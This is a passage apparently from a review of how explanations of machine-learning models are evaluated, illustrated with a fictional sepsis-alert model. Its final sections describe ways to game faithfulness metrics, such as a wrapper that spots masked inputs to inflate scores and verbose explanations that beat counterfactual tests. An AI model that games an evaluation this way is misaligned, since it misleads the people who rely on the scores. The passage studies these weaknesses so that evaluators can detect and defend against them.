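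Petsiuk and colleagues describe the same problem in images. If the test restores an oval patch of pixels on a plain background, the classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which has fewer sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

One remedy is to train the model on altered inputs. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) did this with image classifiers. The classifiers' scores then fell more slowly when the test removed the most important pixels. When the test removed the least important pixels first, the scores rose before they fell, as they should if some of those pixels were evidence against the predicted class. Without the extra training, the scores fell immediately, probably because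 the alterations themselves disturbed the model. The remedy suits developers better than hospitals, because a hospital that retrained a purchased model would no longer be testing the model it bought.

A more recent remedy is to choose the replacement by experiment, without changing the model. Saifullah and colleagues replaced a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of each document's features, trying several kinds of replacement for text, position and image. They kept the replacements that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from unnatural inputs.

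That assumption is doubtful for clinical records, because a replacement can also do little harm to accuracy by leaving the information in place. The patient's earlier lactate would probably lower accuracy the least for this reason. It is therefore necessary to check both accuracy and whether the replacement removes the information it is supposed to remove. One way to check the removal would be to test whether another model can still guess the original value from the altered record.

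The tests can also favour methods that resemble them. Occlusion, which replaces parts of the input, was the most faithful method overall in Saifullah and colleagues' comparison. The comparison used the same replacements to create the explanations and to score them, which gave occlusion an advantage, although it may well be a good method.

### Retraining after removal

Another way to deal with unnatural inputs is to train a new model on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

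- rank the features of every training and test example by importance;
- replace a fixed share of the top-ranked features in each example with an uninformative value;
- train a new model on the altered examples;
- measure how much less accurate it is than the original.

A larger drop in accuracy is a better score. The new model is trained on altered inputs, so a drop should mean that the removed features carried information, not that the inputs were unfamiliar. The original paper repeated the training five times for every method and level of removal, so the test takes a lot of computation.

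On one image dataset, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found no loss of accuracy for three methods, including integrated gradients, until 70% of the pixels were removed. This could mean that the methods chose unimportant pixels, or that the remaining pixels repeated the same information. The original ROAR paper notes that accuracy might not fall until every redundant copy is removed. For example, if a hospital records each blood pressure twice, removing one copy and retraining would not lower accuracy, even if the original model used only that copy.

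As that example shows, ROAR's main flaw as a test of faithfulness is that it scores new models instead of the one we want explained. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset.

Removal can also create new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained model can use the locations of missing pixels. Suppose an explanation always ranks lactate first for patients who deteriorate and age first for those who do not. After removal, a blank lactate field identifies every patient who will deteriorate. The retrained model will be highly accurate, so ROAR will score the explanation poorly even though it found important features.

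Blurring a heatmap can also raise its ROAR score. In the 2021 paper, smoothing the heatmaps from the paper's own method raised their score to about the level of the best two methods, although smoothing adds no information about the network. This is probably because ROAR removes whole regions when the heatmap is smooth, while a speckled heatmap leaves neighbouring pixels that a network can use to fill the gaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop) reports that this bias persists in both ROAR and ROAD, a later test that fills in removed pixels instead of retraining. A high score on either test is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness when one heatmap is much blurrier than the other.

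### Randomising the model

Adebayo and co-workers (2018) proposed a check that changes the model instead of the input. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values layer by layer, starting nearest the output. The network gradually lost what it had learned, so its heatmaps should have changed substantially. Plain gradients passed this check. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that produces sharp images, barely changed when the layers near the output were random. In a second check, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

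We can run a small version of the check on the fictional model by shuffling the eight risks in its table. The Shapley values will normally change. A fixed paragraph from a sepsis guideline, shown to every patient as the "reason" for the risk, will stay the same whatever the model does, so it cannot be a faithful account of the model, even though doctors might find it entirely plausible.

Passing the check proves much less. It shows that an explanation depends on the model, but not that the dependence is correct. A program that used the network's weights to generate random numbers would pass, because it would produce a new heatmap whenever the weights changed. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment is more demanding because it tests whether each heatmap changes in the right place.

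## How are simplicity, stability and predictability scored?

A faithful explanation may still be too long to read, change completely when a repeat blood test gives a slightly different result, or leave a doctor unable to predict the model's next output. Markus and colleagues divide interpretability into parsimony, meaning that an explanation is compact, and clarity, meaning that it gives a single rationale that stays similar for similar cases. Simplicity and stability scores roughly measure these two properties. Predictability depends on how well a reader can predict the model's output, so scoring it automatically requires a machine to replace the reader.

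### Simplicity

The most basic score is the number of features an explanation names. "Lactate and low blood pressure" scores 2. This works poorly for attributions, which usually give every feature some credit. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, the paper that introduced faithfulness correlation, also proposed measuring how evenly an attribution spreads its credit. We divide the size of each attribution by the total to get shares p(i), then calculate their entropy:

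entropy = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

An explanation is simpler when the entropy of its credit across features is lower. The entropy, in nats, is 0 if one feature has all the credit and ln n if n features share it equally.

The fictional patient's Shapley values are 0.320 for lactate (L), 0.295 for low blood pressure (B) and 0.185 for confusion (A). Their shares of the total are 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23, which gives an entropy of 1.07 nats. The maximum for three findings is ln 3, or 1.10, so the explanation scores as almost maximally complex, although a doctor could read its three items in seconds. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of features sharing the credit, which is 2.9 and a more sensible score.

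The entropy also depends on what counts as one feature. If we merge lactate and blood pressure into a single "circulation" score, the entropy falls to 0.54 without any change to the model. Some explanation methods score whole image patches and others score every pixel, so Saifullah and colleagues added up the scores within each word or patch before comparing methods on document-reading models. In that comparison, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, ranked well below every other method for simplicity, but this is a fault only if the models used few features.

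Effective complexity, another score in their comparison, measures simplicity by the number of top-ranked features needed to keep the model's output close to the original. Suppose "close" means within 0.10 of the patient's risk of 0.90, and we mark the other findings as absent. The Shapley order L, B, A needs all three findings because lactate and blood pressure alone give 0.72. The order L, A, B needs only two because lactate and confusion give 0.85.

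### Stability

Yeh and colleagues, who introduced infidelity, also proposed a score for how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly:

max sensitivity = largest ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ for any x′ within distance r of x

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. Lower is better. In practice, software tests a sample of nearby inputs.

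Suppose the fictional model treats lactate above 2.0 as high. The patient's first reading is 2.1, and a repeat test gives 1.9. The risk falls only from 0.90 to 0.85, but the Shapley values change a great deal.

| Finding | Attribution at 2.1 | Attribution at 1.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.320 | 0 | −0.320 |
| B | 0.295 | 0.550 | +0.255 |
| A | 0.185 | 0.200 | +0.015 |

The size of this change is √(0.320² + 0.255² + 0.015²) = 0.41. Both sets of values are exact. They differ because the model has a sharp cut-off and credit shifts to low blood pressure when lactate is normal. Max sensitivity cannot distinguish an unstable explanation from an accurate explanation of an unstable model. The score also depends on r, and for a blood test a natural choice is the test's measurement error.

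Another kind of stability is consistency across retrained models. Researchers train the same type of model several times on the same records, with different random starting weights, and compare the explanations for the same patients. Suppose a retrained model also gives our patient a risk of 0.90, but with attributions of 0.25, 0.36 and 0.19. Lactate and blood pressure have swapped ranks, so the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.5. Again, both explanations may be right, because two equally accurate models can rely to different degrees on findings that largely substitute for each other.

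A program that attributes every model's prediction for every patient to lactate alone would get perfect scores for simplicity and stability without ever running the model. Its explanations would contain one feature, their entropy and max sensitivity would be 0, and they would be identical across retrained models. Real methods can also do well on one property and badly on another. In Saifullah and colleagues' comparison, attention rollout, which combines attention weights across a network's layers, ranked first for stability but was among the worst for simplicity, and its faithfulness varied. Simplicity and stability are therefore reasonable ways to choose between explanations that are about equally faithful, but they are poor evidence of quality by themselves.

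### Training a machine to predict the model

Inference equivariance requires a user to predict the model's output for every possible input, whereas a test of simulatability uses a sample. To avoid recruiting people, researchers train a second model, called a student or simulator, to predict the first model's outputs, and calculate

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them.

This gain is easy to inflate. If the explanation reads "the patient is at high risk, so the alarm will sound", the simulator can copy the answer without learning anything about the model's reasons. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. For each case, the effect of the explanation is +1 if the simulator is right only with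 it, −1 if the simulator is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The corrected score is

LAS = ½ × (average effect in leaking cases + average effect in non-leaking cases).

Suppose a simulator predicts the fictional alarm for 100 patients:

| Explanations | Patients | Right without | Right with | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +0.25 |
| non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 11 | −0.05 |

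The uncorrected gain is 0.19, because accuracy rises from 72% to 91%. The LAS is only 0.10, because the non-leaking explanations slightly lowered accuracy and now count for half of the score.

The correction made a large difference in Hase and colleagues' experiments, which used T5, an early language model, as the simulator. On common-sense multiple-choice questions, one method's explanations let T5 predict 92.3% of the outputs, slightly more than explanations written by people (90.1%). After the correction, the method's explanations scored −1.3 points and the human explanations scored 14.7.

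Three of the paper's authors then checked the simulator by performing the same task on 600 cases. Their results and T5's had a rank correlation of 0.53 for whether an explanation leaked, but only 0.29 for its effect. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, 50 helped the human reader. T5 therefore poorly predicts whether a particular explanation would help a person, although averaging over thousands of cases may partly cancel out the errors. In a separate test, crowd workers' ratings of the explanations did not follow the LAS. Leakage was the best predictor of a high rating.

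*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) objects that it is unclear how averaging the two groups solves the problem when trivial explanations leak the answer, and *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) adds that averaging may fail when leakage is very frequent. Hase and colleagues estimate that 97% of the human explanations in one of their datasets leak the answer. At that rate, the 3% that don't leak determine half of the score.

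*Evaluating Explanations* avoids the problem by showing the student explanations only during training. In the test, the student predicts the model's outputs for new cases without explanations, so it has no answer to copy. This is like a nurse studying last month's alarms with their explanations, then working a shift without any. But the student is a machine, and a result that holds for several kinds of student may not hold for nurses.

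### Simulating a particular use

A clinician seldom needs to predict a model's output. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, which train an algorithm to do the task participants would do in a planned user study. The algorithm receives exactly the information the participants would see, and its accuracy on new cases is the score. The paper covers three uses: predicting a model's output, working out how changing the input would affect that output, and finding faults in a model or its data.

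For the fictional alarm, the task might be to decide which alarms are false. One machine would receive each patient's record and risk, and another would also receive the Shapley values. If the second machine is no more accurate, the Shapley values probably add little information for this task, and a trial with nurses may not be worth its cost. If it is more accurate, the information is there, but a nurse might not be able to use it. The machine can learn from thousands of examples, while a nurse may see ten. (The nurse also has medical knowledge that the machine lacks, so even the negative result is not conclusive.)

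Comparisons of SimEvals with people are encouraging but limited. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, SimEvals reproduced significant differences in people's performance between types of explanation. Replacing people is still unrealistic, according to the survey, partly because cognitive biases also affect their decisions. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared SimEvals with an earlier user study of fraud detection by Amarasinghe and colleagues. Neither found a significant difference between three explanation methods. This agreement is weak support for SimEvals because the sample was small and two tests can easily both find no difference.

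### Predicting answers to related questions

A language model's written explanation of an answer should help a reader predict how the model will answer similar questions. If a model says that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", the reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability and measure it with two scores, using only follow-up questions whose answers the reader can infer from the explanation. Precision is the share of these questions on which the model gives the answer the reader inferred. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions, so it is higher when the explanation applies to more varied cases.

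On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%. Precision had almost no correlation (0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations, so choosing the explanations people like best would not make the model more predictable. When GPT-4 was tested as the reader on these questions, it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 against 0.50. On a second task, choosing the better of two responses, GPT-4 also matched the level of agreement between people, but both levels were low, at 0.30 and 0.27.

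Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, applied the idea to medical advice, using patients' questions to a Taiwanese health website. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions to which each explanation should also apply, then split the explanation into details about the patient and suggested actions. Precision was the share of suggested actions that reappeared in the model's answer to the new question. It was 0.51 when the model gave its reasoning before the answer and 0.59 when it explained afterwards, compared with 0.81 and 0.89 for summaries of news articles.

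The medical figures may reflect more than failures of the explanations. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, and only 52 of its 90 new questions contained all the details. A change in advice can also be appropriate. In an example from the paper, a person with chest pain during exercise adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, and the model now advises stopping it, which would have been very hard to predict from the original explanation.

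As a reader, GPT-4 Turbo agreed fairly well with the human annotators (an average kappa of 0.65, against 0.74 among the humans). But the annotators were students who needed no medical training, and they checked whether a given detail or suggestion appeared in a text. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with them does not show that it can stand in for a clinician who has to anticipate the advice.

### Measuring the gain over no explanation

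High precision can also mean that the model was easy to predict anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore tests the predictor in two phases, first without the explanation and then with it. In both phases, the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the follow-up question. An explanation that only restates the answer gives no advantage, because the predictor already has that answer.

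Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. A negative NSG means that the explanations misled the predictor.

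They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer. Each pair was two records that differed in at most two features, and both records were real, to avoid medically impossible patients. Five language models, most of them among the 18, served as predictors. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across the models, and its average by dataset was highest for diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%). However, about 6% to 15% of each model's explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

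Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations consistently produced larger gains, which they interpret as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the difference was small. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, and the gaps were smaller for the other families. So a model with no access to the inner workings of the one it was explaining could still provide about nine-tenths of the gain. Much of that gain probably comes from general knowledge, such as which findings usually matter in heart disease.

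The gain also depends on the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two Qwen models on more varied behaviour, with five simulators ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The original models' explanations did not improve on the transcript alone. After further training, the explanations helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

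### Do simulators behave like people?

All the readers in Mayne and colleagues' test were language models, which may not use an explanation the way a person would, or at all. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 with only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They apparently shared many of the classifier's mistakes, which left less room for an explanation to improve their predictions.

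In one test, the classifier sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described its dentist concept with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another used words such as "scholarship" and "professor", which counted against the class. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

Hiding the class names creates a different problem. When the simulator must choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1", an explanation can help by revealing which one means "surgeon". Poché and colleagues built a baseline that does only this, and it outscored every genuine explanation method. They recommend including such a baseline in every test with hidden names and using more cases where the classifier is wrong. Their simulators were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently.

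Another useful control is to swap explanations between cases. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a related question, whether adding explanations to the worked examples in a prompt improves a language model's own answers. The results partly held after the swap. A simulator's gain could likewise come partly from the extra text, regardless of its content.

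The most direct comparison of language models with people is discouraging. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the same type of prediction task to language models and 28 volunteers. Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 0.31 and a stronger one's by about 0.15. The volunteers' accuracy rose by only 0.02, from 0.614 to 0.634, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On the questions that people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, whereas random yes-or-no guesses would match 50% of the time.

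Unlike the language models, the volunteers saw only GPT-4's explanations and had to guess every time. The models could decline if they thought the answer did not follow, so some of their gain may come from guessing more often. Even so, an automatic test would have shown a large benefit, whereas the volunteers mostly gained confidence. A doctor who gained confidence but little accuracy could be worse off than with no explanation.

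### Scoring labels for a model's internal features

Researchers also use simulated readers to score descriptions of what happens inside a network. An internal feature is a neuron, or a combination of neurons, that becomes active for certain inputs. Bills and co-workers (2023) at OpenAI automated both the labelling and the scoring in three steps:

- a language model reads texts that activate the feature and writes a label;
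- a language model that sees only the label predicts how active the feature will be on other texts;
- the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose a fictional network reads radiology reports, and one of its features has the label "enlarged heart".

| Sentence | Real activation | Predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| The lungs are clear. | 0 | 0 |
| Heart size is normal. | 0 | 1 |
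| The heart is markedly enlarged. | 8 | 9 |
| There is mild cardiomegaly. | 6 | 5 |
| There is no pleural effusion. | 1 | 0 |
| A pacemaker is in place. | 7 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.97 on the first five sentences but falls to 0.68 when the sixth is added, because the feature also responds to pacemakers. An evaluator who tested only sentences about heart size would miss this, so the test needs a broad sample of texts as well as the ones that activate the feature most.

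Bills and co-workers used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8. Human raters tended to prefer the labels with higher scores, which is some evidence for scoring with a simulated reader, but those raters were not clinicians judging medical features. The score also measures only how well a label predicts a feature's activations. A label could predict them perfectly even if the feature had no effect on the network's diagnosis, so researchers would have to switch the feature off and see whether the diagnosis changes.

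## Do the metrics agree with one another, and can they be gamed?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ranked the fictional patient's explanations differently, although both are faithfulness scores. Shanklin and colleagues trace such differences to three choices behind every score of this type:

- the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which to run the model;
- the assessment rule, meaning what counts as a good result for each altered input;
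- the aggregation rule, meaning how to combine the results into one number.

Comprehensiveness removes the rationale from the input and measures how much the model's score drops. It makes only one comparison, so it has no results to combine. Faithfulness correlation uses many sets of features and combines the results by calculating a correlation. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in terms of the comparisons they make, how they assess each one, and how they combine the results, without changing how any metric ranks explanations. The metrics fall into three groups.

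| What the metric checks | Metrics |
|---|---|
| The attributions predict how far the model's score moves | infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Changing the top features moves the score | comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| The top features support the score by themselves, or changing the others leaves it the same | sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

A single example with four features proves that these metrics can conflict. The model's score is 20 when all four features are present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. With only two features present, the score is 1 for the first and second, 7 for the second and third, 6 for the third and fourth, and 5 for the first and fourth. Shanklin and colleagues compare three sets of attributions, using the top two features of each as its rationale.

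| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different set first. The first set matches the four single drops exactly, so it has a perfect infidelity score. But its top two features alone produce a score of only 1, which gives it the worst sufficiency. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The example proves that rankings can reverse between metrics, but not that such reversals are common.

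The metrics may differ because researchers disagree about what faithfulness is, about which exact question to ask in a given setting, or about how to measure the answer to an agreed question. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second possibility fits best. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of findings alone does not specify one. Faithfulness is therefore an incomplete requirement until we specify what the explanation is for. For example, a doctor who suspects a faulty lactate reading needs to know whether the alarm depends on it, while one who wants to know whether the listed findings would justify an alarm by themselves needs a measure of sufficiency.

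Their test case is the US credit-refusal notice, which has to state the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The credit history and the borrowing each have a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the borrowing would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. This counts against the Shapley ranking if the notice is supposed to help applicants find errors. But that purpose doesn't settle which metric to use, because ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails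 when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one of them leaves the penalty in place.

### How far the rankings agree in practice

Saifullah and colleagues compared explanation methods on eight datasets and four document-reading models. To measure agreement among metrics, they ranked the methods by each metric and calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings. Five faithfulness metrics, including AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, agreed strongly with one another. Sensitivity-n, which also compares the total attribution of a set of features with the drop in the model's output when they are removed, correlated with the other faithfulness metrics at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the others. Three simplicity scores correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.66, but effective complexity had little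 or no correlation with them.

The two outliers were monotonicity and infidelity. Monotonicity is either 0 or 1, and it was usually 0 because a little noise in the model's output is enough to fail the test. Infidelity was almost the same for nearly every method. Saifullah and colleagues consider both metrics unsuitable for this setting. Their version of infidelity adds noise to the input instead of replacing words or image patches, so the result does not show that every version is unsuitable.

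The correlations between AOPC and sufficiency compare averages over whole datasets, and a method that is poor in general will probably do badly on both metrics. The two metrics can therefore agree on average, despite the proof, while conflicting on single inputs.

An earlier study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), tested whether metrics rank explanation methods consistently from one image to the next. Following an approach from psychological testing, it treated each image as a judge that ranks the methods. It used one network trained on small photographs, four heatmap methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The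 highest value for any metric was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a method's heatmap will be the most faithful one for the next image. A doctor sees one patient's explanation at a time, so this result matters more in a clinic than agreement between averages.

Tomsett and colleagues also compared AOPC with a score that correlates each pixel's attribution with the drop in the model's output when that pixel alone is changed. Across images, the correlation between the two metrics ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for a gradient method. Even two versions of AOPC, one replacing pixels with the average colour and the other with random colours, correlated at only 0.58 to 0.77 for the four heatmap methods.

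When Tomsett and colleagues removed the *least* important pixels first, which should barely affect the prediction if the heatmap is good, the ranking of methods reversed and the edge detector was among the best. This is partly because an edge detector gives low importance to large areas of plain colour, and painting over these with the average colour removes little information. They stress that testing one network on one dataset can show only that such metrics *can* be unreliable.

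Metrics for written explanations also conflict. Dhaini and colleagues had language models explain answers to reasoning questions, then labelled each explanation faithful or unfaithful using two metrics. One metric averages three checks:

- whether the explanation can answer questions that the model wrote about it;
- whether the model's answer changes when the explanation is rewritten to support a different answer;
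- whether the model recognises that it lacks information once key words are missing from the question.

The other metric uses only a version of the second check. The two labels differed for about half of the explanations.

That sounds no better than chance, but the cut-off may be partly responsible. The first metric gives a score from 0 to 1, and Dhaini and colleagues labelled only the top quarter of each dataset faithful. The second metric can label any share of the explanations faithful. If it labelled 75% of them faithful, the two sets of labels would differ for at least 50% of the explanations, even if both metrics ranked them in the same order. The choice of metric still mattered when the researchers added the highest-scoring explanations to prompts for school mathematics problems. Compared with randomly chosen explanations, those chosen by the first metric lowered the accuracy of one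 model, Mistral-7B, by 6 percentage points, and those chosen by the second lowered it by 41 points.

### Tests in which the faithful explanation is known

Agreement between metrics cannot prove that they are right, because they may share a fault. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore created cases where they knew which explanation was faithful. They altered a language model to make two versions, one with the false information that Berlin is the capital of France and the other with the false information that London is. Both versions should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful only to the first version.

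To test a metric, they used it to score both explanations against the same version of the model. The metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score, and random scoring would give 0.5. They tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. The table gives each metric's range over the eight combinations of model and task. CC-SHAP appears twice because it applies both to explanations written before the answer and to those written after it.

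| Metric | What it examines | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | whether the answer survives a rewording of the reasoning | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| Adding mistakes | whether errors in the reasoning change the answer | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Early answering | whether cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | whether replacing the reasoning with dots changes the answer | 0.266 | 0.824 |
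| CC-SHAP, reasoning first | whether the same input words matter for the answer and the explanation | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation afterwards | the same | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| Simulatability | whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| Counterfactual edits | whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric, but it was significantly better than chance in only five of the eight combinations. No metric was significantly better than chance on multi-step questions.

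The scores near zero look worse than they are. Simulatability and counterfactual edits have only a few possible outcomes, so the two explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. The low scores therefore show that these metrics rarely distinguish the explanations, not that they favour the unfaithful one. Finer scoring greatly improved another metric, the filler-token test. Its score rose from 0.008 to 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen when Zaman and Srivastava measured how far the model's probabilities moved instead of whether its answer changed.

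CC-SHAP's two highest scores also need caution because both come from the analogies, where the alterations often failed. When the researchers checked, the altered models assigned a higher probability to the explanation meant to be faithful less than half the time. On fact-checking, where the alterations worked well, the filler-token test scored 0.824 with Qwen but only 0.280 with Gemma, which is worse than chance. The four metrics tested on larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve.

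### Bad metrics or different questions?

Shanklin and colleagues interpret the metrics as measuring different things, which explains part of this disagreement. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency would conflict even if researchers could measure both perfectly. But this interpretation does not explain measurement failures such as a monotonicity score that is nearly always 0 or a metric that scores the unfaithful explanation higher in most pairs.

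Two replacement values can measure different things or be two ways of measuring the same thing, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge. Replacing a patient's lactate with a typical value measures something different from replacing it with the patient's earlier value, and a doctor might want to know either. Average and random colours, by contrast, are both attempts to represent missing information, so if the ranking of heatmaps depends on which one the researcher picks, at least one of the rankings is wrong.

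Two other papers find similar faults. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) finds that masking words can push a text so far from the training data that the score depends on undefined behaviour, which may vary dramatically between models. It therefore treats the score as a measure of sensitivity to masking rather than interpretability. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that the same test can remove more information under one attribution method than another, and adjusts the scores for the expected information loss.

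*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several varied metrics and reporting where they disagree. That is good advice, but averaging the metrics would be a mistake, because an average of comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures neither property. It would be better to choose a property first and then apply several metrics that measure it. Disagreement among those metrics is a sign of measurement error, whereas disagreement between metrics of different properties may reflect something about the model.

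### Raising the score without improving the explanation

A metric that works for honest comparisons may stop working once developers try to maximise it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, demonstrated this by putting a wrapper around an ordinary text classifier. The wrapper contains a second model that recognises whether a text is complete, consists only of the highlighted words or lacks them. It then does one of three things:

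- if the text is complete, it passes the text to the original classifier, so the predictions and explanations normally stay the same;
- if the highlighted words are missing, it reports no confidence in the predicted class, which maximises comprehensiveness;
- if only the highlighted words are present, it reports full confidence, which gives the best possible sufficiency.

The table gives the comprehensiveness scores for film reviews. The classifier's accuracy score (F1) was 92.4 in every row, with and without the wrapper.

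| Explanation | Original | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Randomly highlighted words scored higher with the wrapper than any real method did without it. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the wrapper raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.03 to 0.73. Sufficiency rose less, by an average of 0.05 on the reviews, because the classifier was already about 86% confident when it saw only the highlighted words.

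The trick works because a text with missing words is easy to tell from a real one, and the same is probably true of an X-ray with blank squares. It would be harder with the fictional deterioration model, where a record without high lactate describes another possible patient, so the wrapper would have to change real predictions. The trick also requires control of the model, so it poses little risk to a hospital comparing several explanations of a single model it trusts. The risk is greater when a hospital compares scores reported by competing vendors, because each vendor controls its own model.

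EVAL-X, a test that Jethani and co-workers introduced in 2021, was meant to prevent a related kind of cheating, in which the highlighted words merely signal the answer. For instance, an explanation could highlight a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on texts with random words missing, then checks whether it can classify a text from the highlighted words alone. Hsia and colleagues gamed it by highlighting the ten words in each review that were most typical of the predicted class, without examining how the classifier had used them. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% that the test did not detect the problem. With 100 words, the evaluator was right 92.4% of the time.

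Later work builds on the remedy of training the model on altered inputs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) masks some of the input during training. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model with random masking that is independent of any explanation, and limits how much is removed during the test so that the inputs stay similar to those seen in training. It recovered the known ranking of explanation methods better than earlier metrics did. Both approaches make the scores fairer when the developer is honest, but a dishonest developer could add a wrapper after training. The evaluator could fine-tune the model, which might erase some of the wrapper's behaviour, but this brings back the problem of testing an altered model.

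In the counterfactual test for written explanations, researchers insert a word into the input and, if the prediction changes, check whether the explanation mentions the word. A model can get a perfect score by repeating its whole input as the explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, call a metric gameable to a given score if a model can reach that score when its mentions of words are unrelated to the words' effects. They prove that the counterfactual test is gameable up to the maximum score, but that a correlational version, which compares the words that changed the prediction with the words the explanation mentions, is not gameable above zero.

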